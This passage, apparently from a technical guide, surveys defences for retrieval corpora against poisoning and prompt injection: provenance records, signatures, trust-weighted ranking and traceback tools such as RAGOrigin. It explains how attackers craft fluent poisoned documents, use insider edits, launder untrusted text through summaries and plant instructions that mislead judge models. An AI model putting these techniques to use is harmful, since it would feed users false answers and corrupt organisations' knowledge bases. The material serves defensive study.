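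Security manuals are probably the documents most often flagged by mistake. A chapter on prompt injection may contain dozens of trigger words and quote several attacks in full, and a guide to securing a server is full of orders to disable, override or bypass something. A classifier has little evidence that the author is describing an attack rather than attempting one. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 5.7% for its combined defences and found that most of the wrong flags fell on instruction-like text, such as documentation of system commands. Because the errors are concentrated in such text, a company might lose one document in twenty overall but half of its security team's wiki, which staff would want to consult during an incident.

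Better training data helps a good deal. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Standard probes flagged 92–98% of harmless text formatted to look like an injection. When the researchers added matched harmless examples to the training data and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 3–16%. With the threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications not included in the training data, false alarms stayed low but detection varied with the model. The same training data also improved an ordinary text filter, which is the more useful result for ingestion.

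A company could do something similar with its own manuals and incident reports. Either way, it should measure false positives separately for each source before letting a scanner quarantine documents. Exempting the security wiki would be easier, but anyone with edit rights could then add text there that the scanner wouldn't check.

### Improbable wording

Perplexity filters avoid this problem because they don't measure what a text is about, and they work well against crude attacks. According to *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* (ICLR 2026), poisoned texts from earlier attacks often differ so sharply from normal text that a trivial perplexity filter reaches an AUC of at least 0.9. AUC, the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an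 AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

An AUC of 0.9 is less useful than it may seem when poisoned documents are rare. If the scores of poisoned and harmless documents followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with that AUC would catch only about 30% of the poisoned documents at a false positive rate of 1%. To catch 90%, it would have to flag about 30% of the harmless ones.

Poison written in fluent prose largely escapes perplexity filters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, found that a perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of the retrieved poison from two attacks that ignore fluency, but only 21% to 62% from one that accounts for it. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured AUCs of 0.548 on Natural Questions, 0.760 on HotpotQA and 0.197 on the finance corpus FiQA. A value below 0.5 means that the filter tends to rate genuine documents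 as more suspicious than poisoned ones. The poisoned texts on FiQA had an average perplexity of 11.4, while the genuine financial texts averaged 20.1 and varied widely. Flagging low perplexity instead would not solve this, because it would penalise the best-written genuine documents.

A possible refinement is to look for uneven text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found the perplexity of a whole text ineffective, so its method splits each text in two and compares the parts. This should help when somebody attaches a garbled string to a readable paragraph, but much less when the whole text is fluent.

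### Detectors that need a question

Several of the stronger published defences cannot run at ingestion in their current form because they need a user's question as input. One example is GMTP, by Kim and colleagues. For each retrieved document, it finds the words that contribute most to the similarity with the question, hides them one at a time, and has a second model estimate how likely each original word was in its position. Words inserted only to raise the similarity are usually very hard to predict, so GMTP removes a document when the estimated likelihood of its least predictable key words falls below a threshold. With one common retriever, it removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents retrieved in all three attacks, including the fluent one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may still miss naturally written false information, which they did not test.

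FilterRAG, from Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also needs the question, which a small model answers from each retrieved passage separately. The filter then counts how often words related to the question or that answer appear in the passage, and divides by the number of different words in the passage. A passage with 40 different words and 10 appearances of related words scores 0.25, which is above the default limit of 0.2, so FilterRAG discards it. Edemacu and colleagues warn that a low limit can remove clean texts. A well-written FAQ entry seems especially likely to be removed, because it repeats the question and answers it briefly.

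| Method | What it needs besides the document | Can run at ingestion |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and similar classifiers | Nothing | Yes |
| Language-model judge | Nothing | Yes |
| DataSentinel | A secret string that it generates | Yes |
| Perplexity filter | Nothing | Yes |
| GMTP | The question and access to the retriever | No |
| FilterRAG | The question | No |

A team could run GMTP or FilterRAG at ingestion against a list of expected questions, but that would protect only the questions on the list.

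Recent examples of fact-checking with a language model also run only after a user asks a question. *MIRAGE* (2026) retrieves passages for the question, checks whether claims from different sources support or contradict each other, and makes the model answer without documents if the evidence is too unreliable. *ShieldRAG* (2026) has the model filter out unsupported claims, then combine what remains with its own knowledge. The question limits the check to a handful of passages and claims, whereas a checker at ingestion would have to consider every claim in every new document.

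*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is closer to an ingestion check. It also runs at question time, but some of its signals need only the document, such as override phrases, odd formatting and contradictions between a text's first and second halves. Each test included about 15 altered documents and 85 clean samples. The system caught every injected instruction, 53% of added contradictions, 20% of subtle changes in wording and none of the swaps of one name or number for another. It wrongly flagged at most one clean sample per test. The researchers counted an altered document as missed even when the retriever had not fetched it, so the real detection rates may be somewhat higher.

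Changing a refund period from 30 days to 90 is such a swap. General knowledge doesn't help either, because a model has no independent source for one company's refund policy. The useful evidence would be the previous version of the page and the name of the person who changed it.

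## Recording who wrote each document, when, and how it arrived

Suppose someone with no say over refunds changed the 30-day refund period on a company's wiki page last week. The page's wording doesn't show this, so the company can find it out only if its software stored the facts as the page came in. RAND's *Data Provenance* adopts IBM's definition, in which a provenance record follows data "as it moves through various processes and transformations". For a retrieval corpus, those processes include extraction, splitting and embedding, so the record has to describe the company's own software as well as the author.

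### The record for one document

If the support manager, whose account is hlund, saves the refund policy to the wiki, the record might look like this. It includes a hash, a short code that software computes from a file or text and that changes if the content does. The hashes here are made up and shortened.

| Field | Example | Reason to store it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Company wiki, Policies section, page 412 | To find the original again |
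| Author | hlund | To know whom to ask |
| Check on the author's identity | Company login with a security key | To know how far to believe the name |
| Time of writing | 3 March 2026, 09:12 | To put versions in order |
| Time of ingestion | 3 March 2026, 09:20 | To detect a sudden rush of documents |
| File hash | 8c41 | To detect later changes |
| Version | 1 | To find earlier text |
| Ingestion path | Wiki connector, hourly run | To know which write path the document used |
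| Parser | Name and version | To find files that a faulty parser misread |
| Embedding model | Name and version | To avoid comparing embeddings from different models |

Each chunk then needs a link to this record, its position in the document and a hash of its own text.

The time of ingestion is much harder to fake than the time of writing, because it comes from the company's own server. The source supplies the time of writing, and an author can often set it to anything.

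A name is also of little use without the field below it. Anyone can type a colleague's name into the author property of a Word file, and a support ticket may carry only an email address that the sender typed into a form. Web pages are even harder to attribute, because many have no named author and the encrypted connection only shows which domain served the page. The record for such a page should contain the address, the time of the visit and a hash of the copy, with "unknown" as the author. Even a record like this for Germain's hot-dog article would have shown that the only source for his championship was his own website.

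Copying text can separate it from the record of its original source. If an employee pastes a paragraph from an article into the wiki, the record will name the employee, whose identity the company has verified. Every field will be correct, but a reader will still get the wrong idea of where the claim came from. The connector can search for the same hash among chunks it already holds, but it will miss the match if even one word has changed.

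### An edit, a re-split and a deletion

In June, an account called tmeyer changes the refund period from 30 days to 90. In September, the team that runs the assistant switches to smaller chunks, and in November hlund deletes the page. The history of the chunk that contains the refund period looks like this:

| Date | Event | Chunk hash | Parent hash | Author of last change | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
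| 3 March | First ingestion | a17f | None | hlund | 9 June |
| 9 June | Edit, 30 days to 90 | c52e | a17f | tmeyer | 1 September |
| 1 September | Re-split, first half | 07bd | c52e | tmeyer | 15 November |
| 1 September | Re-split, second half | e930 | c52e | hlund | 15 November |

After the June edit, a reviewer can follow the parent hash from the new text to the old and easily see the changed number. A pipeline that overwrites the old chunk destroys this evidence.

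*LiveVectorLake* (Prajapati, 2026) describes a store that keeps a version history of its documents. The software splits documents at paragraph breaks and hashes every chunk. When a document comes in again, it compares the new hashes with the old ones and embeds only the chunks that are new or changed. The search index holds only current chunks, while a cheaper archive keeps every version and marks it as active, superseded or deleted. Each version has a start date, an end date, a version number and a parent hash.

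In a test on 100 synthetic documents with five versions each, an update reprocessed 10–15% of the content, compared with 85–95% for the usual method. Prajapati checked 50 updates by hand and found that the store had detected all 147 changes. This is almost guaranteed because different text gets a different hash, although the store ignores changes to capitals and some spacing. Investigators can also search the corpus as it stood on a past date to see what the assistant would have found then. These searches took a median of 1.2 seconds.

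Prajapati built the store for efficiency and compliance, not to catch poisoning. A company using it for security would have to add an author field, since none of the four version fields is for the author. It would also have to list every origin of a chunk, because identical paragraphs share a single embedding to save space. For example, if a customer pastes a sentence from the refund policy into a ticket, the same chunk comes from both documents. If the record listed only one, the company might confuse the two sources.

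The September re-split changes no text, so the new chunks should inherit their authors and original ingestion times. If the software stamps them all with 1 September instead, every old document will seem to have arrived that day, and a monitor for sudden convergence will be useless until someone corrects the dates. Only the first half contains tmeyer's edit, so hlund remains the author of the second. If a re-split joins paragraphs by two people, the new chunk needs both names.

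The November deletion removes the chunks from the search index immediately but leaves the history intact. Without that history, nobody could explain why the assistant promised a customer 90 days in October.

Summaries cause more damage than splitting, because a summary's text matches none of its sources. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, warns that a summary can score well on recall and still lose attributions that an auditor will need. No later step can recover them. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports a similar loss in working software that merged similar lessons agents had learned. The merging step rebuilt each entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any others, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers now run an automated test to check that the fields survive. A company could test its own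 pipeline the same way, using a document with every field filled in.

*LMLineage* (2026) tries to attribute each sentence of a model's output to its sources by percentage. In one recorded session, it traced a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model itself. The evidence so far consists of demonstrations. Storing a list of every chunk that went into a summary is less precise, but any pipeline can do it.

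### What hashes and signatures prove

SHA-256, the hash function in Prajapati's store, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. If today's hash matches the one from March, the text has not changed since March.

A matching hash doesn't show who wrote the text. It also doesn't show that the text is unchanged if an attacker can change the stored hash, so keeping the hash in the same database as the chunk, under the same password, gives little protection.

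To sign a document digitally, the author's software combines the document's hash with a private key that only the author should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for exactly this text. A certificate from an issuer that the company trusts connects the key to a name, and a time-stamp from a trusted service shows that the file existed by a certain time. These checks don't test whether the text is accurate, so they will all succeed if tmeyer signs the page with the incorrect 90-day refund period.

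An attestation is a signed statement about a document's origin that software can check. Photographs and software packages already have standards for this. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) defines a manifest, which is a signed set of claims about how somebody made or edited a file. C2PA (2025) bases trust in these manifests on X.509 certificates, which also secure websites and PDF signatures. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the standard should only establish that the claims belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering, not judge whether the provenance data is good or bad.

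A plain text file has no obvious place for a manifest, so C2PA encodes it in invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors. *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) brought this method to the attention of Unicode's technical committee. The *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* on PyPI also supports comment blocks and, in web pages, script or link tags. Scanners for hidden text tend to delete invisible characters, comments and script tags, so the connector should verify the manifest and copy it into the record before any cleaning starts. It also needs one hash of the original file and another of the cleaned text, because the signature covers only the original. C2PA also permits storing manifests in a separate repository, which avoids the conflict with the scanner.

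Stolen accounts are a harder problem. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, uses attestations to show which build system produced a package. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release pipeline of TanStack, a set of popular web-development tools, and published malicious versions through it. Kurmi (2026) found that those versions carried valid SLSA attestations. Three weeks later, attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised account to put malware into at least 32 packages, bypassing code review. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the attestations were accurate because Red Hat's pipeline had built the packages.

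A thief with hlund's password could do the same to the refund policy. The record would name hlund, and the signature would be valid if the wiki automatically signs for whoever is logged in. The record is still useful once the theft is discovered, because it lists everything the account changed.

### RAGShield

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, applies the supply-chain approach to retrieval corpora in government. Every document needs an attestation with its hash, source, level of trust, signing key, time and signature. The original design has five layers:

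1. At ingestion, software verifies the attestation and looks for hidden text.
2. At retrieval, the ranking takes the trust level of each source into account.
3. A check for insiders compares each new document with the existing corpus. It looks for contradictions of authoritative sources, claims that no other document supports, and numbers far from the established ones.
4. Answers cite the provenance of their sources, and labels on personal data restrict its use.
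5. A log connects each question to its answer, and staff review flagged answers.

Patil tested the design on 500 passages from Natural Questions, with 63 attack documents and 200 queries. The table gives the attack success rate for five kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | No defence | Layer 1 only | Layer 3 only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
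| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider using hidden text | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

Attestations gave no protection against insiders, who can sign false documents as easily as true ones. The false positive rate was zero.

The test is not very realistic. The attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time with no defence, while PoisonedRAG reached 97% on a Natural Questions corpus more than 5,000 times larger. The insider check also stopped every attack by itself, so the results cannot show how much the attestations add. Patil only simulated the signatures, so the test leaves out lost keys, careless signing and authors who never sign. Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signing system yet, though the US Government Publishing Office does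 sign the Federal Register.

The insider check failed against edits to existing documents because it examined only new documents and took the existing ones as its baseline. When Patil replaced 20 documents already in the corpus with copies that each differed in a single number, the attack success rate was 17.5%. An edit to the refund page is an attack of this kind. Patil recommends storing the hash of every document at deployment and requiring a new attestation for any change. An insider could still sign the change, but could no longer make it unnoticed. The baseline also has to be clean. When 5% of it was already poisoned, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, and when 10% was poisoned, 12.9%.

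A later version of *RAGShield* focuses on numbers. Its software extracts each amount from a document, works out what it refers to and compares it with the figure in other sources. It also flags changes that fall outside the government's usual update schedule. Patil built 430 attacks from 2,742 passages of US tax publications, and the software caught all of them. A defence that compared embeddings missed 82%, because changing a number in a passage barely changes its embedding. When a tax deduction was raised from $15,000 to $65,000, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

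The perfect score is partly due to tuning, because Patil had extended the extraction rules after studying the amounts they missed in the same passages. When Patil simulated attackers who knew how the extractor worked, 31% of their attempts got past it. The false positive rate was again zero, but the harmless sample consisted of 100 Wikipedia passages with no government figures for the software to check. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a company actually extends its refund period and the new page contradicts every old one.

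Comparing sources also relies on most of them being right. In a test with three sources, detection fell from 83% to 46% when all three contained the false figure. An attacker could create this situation without stealing three accounts. If a planted web page convinces three honest employees, each may repeat the claim in their own document, and the software will count the three properly signed documents as independent confirmations. A field for the source each author relied on would expose the common origin if authors filled it in.

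### Expert votes and shared ledgers

RAGShield leaves one organisation in charge of the corpus and its records. *D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) instead has a group of experts for each subject decide which documents to admit. A member proposes a document along with its sources, the others compare the two, and the document enters the database if 70% of the members approve. The group then writes hashes of the document and its sources to a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that no single member can alter past entries.

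To prevent favouritism, D-RAG hides who proposed a document. A cryptographic proof shows that the proposer belongs to the group without revealing which member it is. This is a strange choice for a provenance system, because if one member turns out to be planting false documents, nobody can look up what else that member proposed.

Andersen and colleagues measured speed and the ranking of search results, but did not test the system with poisoned documents. The cryptographic steps took less than 0.6 seconds with up to 100 members. Reviewing the documents would take far longer, because ten experts who each review 10,000 documents a month would have to write 100,000 reviews. Voting seems better suited to a small collection of medical guidelines than to a company wiki.

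Liu, Che and Li (2026), in *TrustRAG*, also use expert committees, whose members score documents in secret. They state that a high score means the committee approved the document, not that the document is true. Their ledger stores the document's owner, a hash of its text and a hash of its embedding. The embedding hash is a sensible addition to any provenance record, because someone with database access could replace an embedding without changing the text. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) uses a ledger to store sources' reliability scores, so that no administrator can quietly raise one.

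A ledger makes most sense when several hospitals or agencies share a corpus and none of them wants another to control the records. A single company can use a Merkle tree, which is much simpler, to protect its chunks from tampering. The software hashes every chunk, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. *A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital credential certification system* (2026) explains that a change to any item changes the root, and that checking one item requires only the hashes that connect it to the root. Checking one of the 2.7 million texts in PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions corpus would take about 22 hashes, and the company would have to sign only the root.

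Liu, Che and Li describe Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol by Shukla and Joshi that attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to every retrieved chunk and lets the assistant make a claim only if all the chunks supporting it pass the check. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers two provenance defences, this protocol and D-RAG. The protocol depends on a single signer, so anyone who controls the signer's key can add a false document and sign a new Merkle root.

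## Using provenance to admit, rank and remove documents

A company can use a provenance record at three points. When a document arrives, the admission gate can refuse or hold it because of its source. When somebody asks a question, the retriever can rank chunks from less trusted sources lower. When a source turns out to be bad, the company can use the record to find everything else that came from it.

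### Admitting documents by source

The company has to build the gate into its own pipeline, because the search software may not provide one. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, point out that FAISS, a common library for searching embeddings, has no notion of who owns a document or who may write one. A simple gate gives each write path its own rule:

| Source | Rule | What the rule costs |
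|---|---|---|
| Policy pages, edited by their owners | Admit at once | A stolen account gets straight in |
| Other wiki pages | Admit with a lower trust label | Some good pages rank too low |
| Files that others share with an employee | Hold until the employee accepts | Joint projects wait |
| Support tickets | Keep out of answers about policy | The assistant misses newly reported faults |
| Web pages | Hold for a week | News arrives late |

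The third rule would have stopped Zenity Labs' demonstration, in which Copilot indexed a file that the victim had never accepted. A hold on web pages helps only if someone reviews them during the hold, because otherwise Germain's hot-dog article would still have fooled the chatbots a week later.

Review also takes a lot of time. If 2,000 of the 10,000 documents that arrive in a month need two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 67 hours. Most companies will therefore want to admit some documents they don't fully trust and account for that uncertainty at retrieval.

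### Adding trust to the ranking

The usual way to do this is to add a trust term to the similarity score:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=w_s\cdot\cos(q,d)+w_t\cdot\tau(d)$$

$\tau(d)$ is the trust value of the chunk's source, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ set how much similarity and trust count. Karunanidhi (2026) tested a formula of this kind in *Utility Under Attack*, using Aegis, an open-source memory for AI agents that stores past conversations and retrieves them much as a retrieval system retrieves chunks. Aegis gives untrusted sources a trust value of 0, unknown ones 0.5, internal ones 0.7, and two higher levels 0.85 and 1. Whoever writes a memory can lower its trust level but can't raise it above their own. The full formula has three more terms (one is for age), which the example below treats as equal for both chunks.

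Suppose a customer's support ticket contains a false refund period and repeats the wording of a likely question. The ticket has a similarity score of 0.92 with the question, while the genuine policy page scores 0.60.

| Chunk | Similarity | Trust | Score at $w_s$ = 0.60, $w_t$ = 0.15 | Score at $w_s$ = 0.45, $w_t$ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy page | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.360 + 0.105 = 0.465 | 0.270 + 0.245 = **0.515** |
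| Poisoned ticket | 0.92 | 0 | 0.552 + 0 = **0.552** | 0.414 + 0 = 0.414 |

The ticket stays first at the lower trust weight but not at the higher one. An untrusted chunk outranks an internal one when its similarity lead exceeds $0.7\,w_t/w_s$, which is 0.175 for the first pair of weights and 0.544 for the second. The ticket's lead is 0.32, the same lead that Karunanidhi's poisoned memories had over the genuine evidence.

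### 360 false memories

Karunanidhi measured both pairs of weights on LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each question among about 50 past chat sessions. For each of 120 questions, a language model made up a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it. In one exchange, the user asks how many Spotify playlists they have and the assistant answers 15, when the true number is 20. The model wrote each exchange in one pass, without checking how well it ranked.

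The resulting 360 poisoned memories made up about 1.2% of the corpus. They entered the corpus as untrusted, while the genuine conversations entered as internal. For each question, the system retrieved 15 memories, and Claude Sonnet 5 used them to answer.

| Configuration | Correct answers (of 120) | Poisoned share of retrieved memories | Questions with poison ranked first | p, compared with no trust weighting |
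|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus | 102 (85.0%) | 0% | 0% | |
| Poisoned, no trust weighting | 36 (30.0%) | 20.0% | 100% | |
| Poisoned, $w_t$ = 0.15 | 38 (31.7%) | 20.0% | 87% | 0.80 |
| Poisoned, $w_t$ = 0.35 | 57 (47.5%) | 8.8% | 2% | 0.0015 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which compares two configurations on the same questions and counts only the questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. A value of 0.80 means chance alone would often produce a difference as large as two questions.

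The weight of 0.15 was the default in the released software. Karunanidhi, whose company makes Aegis, had chosen it by intuition, and a three-line calculation with the margin formula would have shown that it was too small. The higher weight brought back 21 correct answers, but 45 fewer than the clean corpus gave.

With no trust weighting, three of the 15 retrieved memories were poisoned, so the attack caused failures without poisoning a majority of them. In some of these failures, the model declined to answer rather than giving a false answer.

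Aegis's content screening refused none of the 360 poisoned memories. It checks each new memory for malformed input, secrets such as passwords, and known injection patterns, and can then pass it to a language model. With that last stage on, the pipeline caught 83% of a standard set of indirect prompt injections and flagged 3.5% of the harmless sentences in NotInject. While loading the benchmark's genuine conversations, it refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges because they contained text that looked like passwords.

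Karunanidhi doubts that a better scanner would have helped, because it would have needed the right answer in advance, as with the false refund period.

### When the genuine evidence is untrusted

In that experiment only the poison was untrusted, so the trust label worked as an answer key. Karunanidhi therefore built two more corpora.

In the first, 18.7% of the corpus was harmless but untrusted, so about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless. The higher trust weight still raised correct answers from 38 to 84 of 120. But none of the harmless untrusted memories contained evidence for an answer, so ranking untrusted memories lower removed distractions as well as poison. The 84 is therefore a best case.

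The second corpus contained no poison, and the memories that held the answers were untrusted. The model answered 103 of the 120 questions correctly without trust weighting, but only five with $w_t$ at 0.35. At that setting, none of the memories that held an answer reached the model, and in 96% of cases it replied that it didn't know.

The collapse happens because, at these weights, an untrusted chunk can score at most 0.45, even if it matches the question perfectly, and an internal chunk scores higher than that once its similarity passes 0.46. Suppose the only description of a laptop fault is in a customer's ticket. With a similarity of 0.90, the ticket scores 0.405 and ranks below an internal page about parking, which has a similarity of 0.41 and scores 0.43.

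Few real corpora are this extreme, but Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so if a tenth of the evidence comes from untrusted sources, the assistant loses about a tenth of the questions it could have answered. An attacker could exploit this without writing anything false, by getting a genuine source labelled untrusted. Refusing the same documents at ingestion would lose the same answers, but the company would have a list of what it had refused.

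The higher weight also excluded poison less effectively than harmless text. It removed every harmless untrusted memory from the results in the first mixed corpus, but poison still made up 8.8% of the results in the original experiment. Text written to match a question is more likely to stay in the results despite a trust penalty than text that merely contains the answer.

Karunanidhi concludes that no value of $w_t$ works in a sum like this, because a weight large enough to stop the attacker also shuts out everyone else who is untrusted. That is a strong claim, given that the evidence comes from one memory system, one embedding model and two settings of the weight. However, the margin formula applies to any such sum, so a company can calculate its own margin before choosing a weight.

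### Other ways to use trust in ranking

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies similarity and authority in separate steps instead of summing them. The retriever first picks twice as many chunks as it needs by similarity alone, then keeps the half with the highest authority. A document gains authority when later documents build on it, much as Google's PageRank scores a web page by its links, and an author's earlier documents lend authority to new ones. On a poisoned version of MS-MARCO, the method improved accuracy by about 10–15%. That dataset has no authors or dates, so the gain came entirely from links that a language model inferred between texts, and the benefit of author records has not been measured.

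The first step keeps the parking page out of the results if ten other chunks are closer to the question, but the customer's ticket still loses its place when five of those ten have more authority. Jia and colleagues admit that a new author with a real discovery starts with low authority, and they did not measure how often their method suppresses such reports. Their field is threat intelligence, where the first report of an attack is often the most valuable.

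In one example, an attacker publishes a blog post saying that a web domain is harmless, then uses the domain to spread malware. When documents were ranked by similarity alone, the model answered that the domain was harmless. When the ranking also used authority scores, the model answered that it didn't know, which is the right answer when no reliable source has described the domain.

TriShieldRAG combines a text check at ingestion, a trust ranking in which similarity counts least, and a vote among three language models. It cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. Mohanty and colleagues then reformatted the poisoned documents so that all 500 passed the text check. The attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence, so the trust ranking and the vote contributed nothing once the text check had failed.

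Karunanidhi proposes, but has not built or tested, a cap on the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted sources. With a cap of one in five, the customer's ticket about the laptop fault could still reach the model, but five poisoned tickets could not fill the context. Results from Mohanty and colleagues give a rough idea of the remaining risk. With their own ranking and vote running, attacks succeeded 13% of the time when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned and 42% when two were. A cap of one in five therefore looks much safer than a cap of two in five, though neither stops an attacker who needs only one document.

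All these methods assume that the label is correct. Karunanidhi cites an argument by Louck that an attacker can launder an untrusted text by getting the assistant to summarise it or a trusted tool to repeat it. The new text then carries the label of the summariser or the tool. To prevent this, a summary should inherit the lowest trust level among its sources.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

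Some poisoned documents will get through ingestion checks, and a user's complaint may be the first sign of them. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that starts from a question and the wrong answer a user has reported. It retrieves the top five texts and asks a language model whether each one is written to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the texts that are, retrieves again, and stops when it has found five harmless ones. The search has to be repeated because an attacker may have planted 40 texts, and removing the top five would only bring up the next five.

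The researchers tested three attacks on three datasets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. The false negative rate was at most 3.2% and the false positive rate at most 2.7%. The false positive rate covers only the few texts that the system examines. If each trace examines five harmless texts, a 2.7% rate means about one wrongly flagged document for every seven complaints.

In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) presented RAGOrigin, a later system from much the same group as RAGForensics, and reported a serious weakness in the earlier system. They tested nine attacks, four of which make the assistant refuse to answer instead of giving a false answer. On Natural Questions, RAGForensics missed 61–80% of the poisoned texts from those four. After the researchers removed the texts it had found, the attacks still succeeded 68–93% of the time. Instructions inside the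 poisoned texts had misled the model that was judging them.

RAGOrigin relies less on a model's verdict:

1. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and takes the texts in groups of five.
2. It has a language model answer the question from each group in turn, and stops when half of the groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer.
3. It scores every text in those groups on three measures: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and how probable the text makes the wrong answer.
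4. It averages the three scores and divides the texts into two clusters. The cluster with the higher average is the poisoned one.

Across five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed almost no poisoned ones. Removing the texts it flagged cut the success rate of every attack to 1% or less. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees. The system also remained effective when the researchers deleted every text containing the correct answer, as a malicious administrator might.

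Dividing texts into two clusters always produces a suspect group, even when the model's mistake wasn't caused by poisoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the corpus probably didn't cause the mistake. This test identified 97% of the mistakes unrelated to poisoning.

Both systems act only after somebody notices an error. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes TRACE, which runs before the assistant answers. For each retrieved document, TRACE calculates which words most influence the model's tendency to begin its answer with "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words appear in several documents, it repeats the calculation with those words as the target, and raises an alert if the pattern persists. The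 words it finds are often the answer the attacker wants the assistant to give. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE identified that answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and over 70% on HotpotQA.

TRACE took about one second per question with two of the three models in a comparison, while RAGForensics took between five and nine. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't be used with most commercial models. At a balanced setting, it caught 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three harmless documents supported the same correct answer, though that test had only 17 questions. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE as a first screen, and it is not designed to catch a single poisoned document.

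### From one document to the others

A tracer finds the texts behind one answer. If an attacker has planted five texts for each of 100 questions, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments, tracing the answer behind one complaint finds five of the 500. If all 500 came from one account, operators can use the provenance record to find the other 495.

Suppose a customer complains in October that the assistant promised 90 days to return a laptop, and the tracer returns chunk 07bd. Its record names tmeyer as the author of the last change and c52e as the parent. A reviewer can then search the records for related text:

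| Search | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Chunks that tmeyer changed last | Other edits from the same account |
| Chunks with the same hash | Exact copies in tickets or other pages |
| Summaries that list 07bd or c52e as a source | Text that repeats the false period in other words |
| Documents that rely on the same outside source | Honest colleagues who believed the same web page |
| Documents that took the same path on the same day | Other accounts the attacker may control |

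The searches become less precise towards the bottom of the table. Exact copies can go into quarantine at once, but the results of the last search should be reviewed first, because most documents that arrived through the wiki on 9 June will be harmless. The search on the parent hash also needs care, because it returns e930, which is hlund's half of the page and is correct.

When a page has been edited, the reviewer should restore the earlier text rather than delete the page. Deleting it would leave the assistant with no refund period, or with whatever an old support ticket mentions. The version history still holds a17f, which gives 30 days, so the reviewer can restore that version and ask the question again. The company also has to clear any stored answers because, as Mohanty and colleagues note, a poisoned answer stays in the cache after the document that caused it is gone.

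Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could report a correct answer as wrong to get harmless documents removed, and they recommend that a person check each case. A false report does more damage when the company removes documents by source, since one report against hlund could remove the whole policy section. Removing everything from hlund may also be unnecessary. If a thief used the account for two days in June, only the changes from those two days are suspect. Quarantining documents instead of deleting them also makes a mistake easy to reverse.

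### Valid owners who are not honest

A valid owner may still be lying, like the insiders in RAGShield's test, and ranking by source trust would then favour that owner's documents.

Tying each document to an identity still makes an attack slower and easier to undo. If the company lets each account add 20 documents a week, an attacker needs 25 weeks to plant 500 with one account, or one week with 25 accounts. During those 25 weeks, any complaint that leads to one of the documents exposes the others planted so far, because they share an account.

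A per-account limit works best where an attacker can't easily get more accounts. It is a convincing defence for a company wiki, because employees have one account each and would risk their jobs by abusing it. Anyone with an email address can open a dozen helpdesk accounts, and a new web domain costs a few dollars. For those sources, the company could limit the whole write path or each paying customer instead, but honest customers would then compete with the attacker for the same places. A volume limit also doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one document. In that case, the provenance record helps only after somebody notices the wrong answer.

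## Finding groups of near-identical documents in embedding space

A provenance check will find little evidence against an attacker who opens five helpdesk accounts and files one ticket from each. But because all five tickets give the same wrong answer to the same question, their embeddings will probably be close together. Software can search for such groups before anybody asks the question, without needing the correct answer for comparison.

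### Why poisoned documents lie close together

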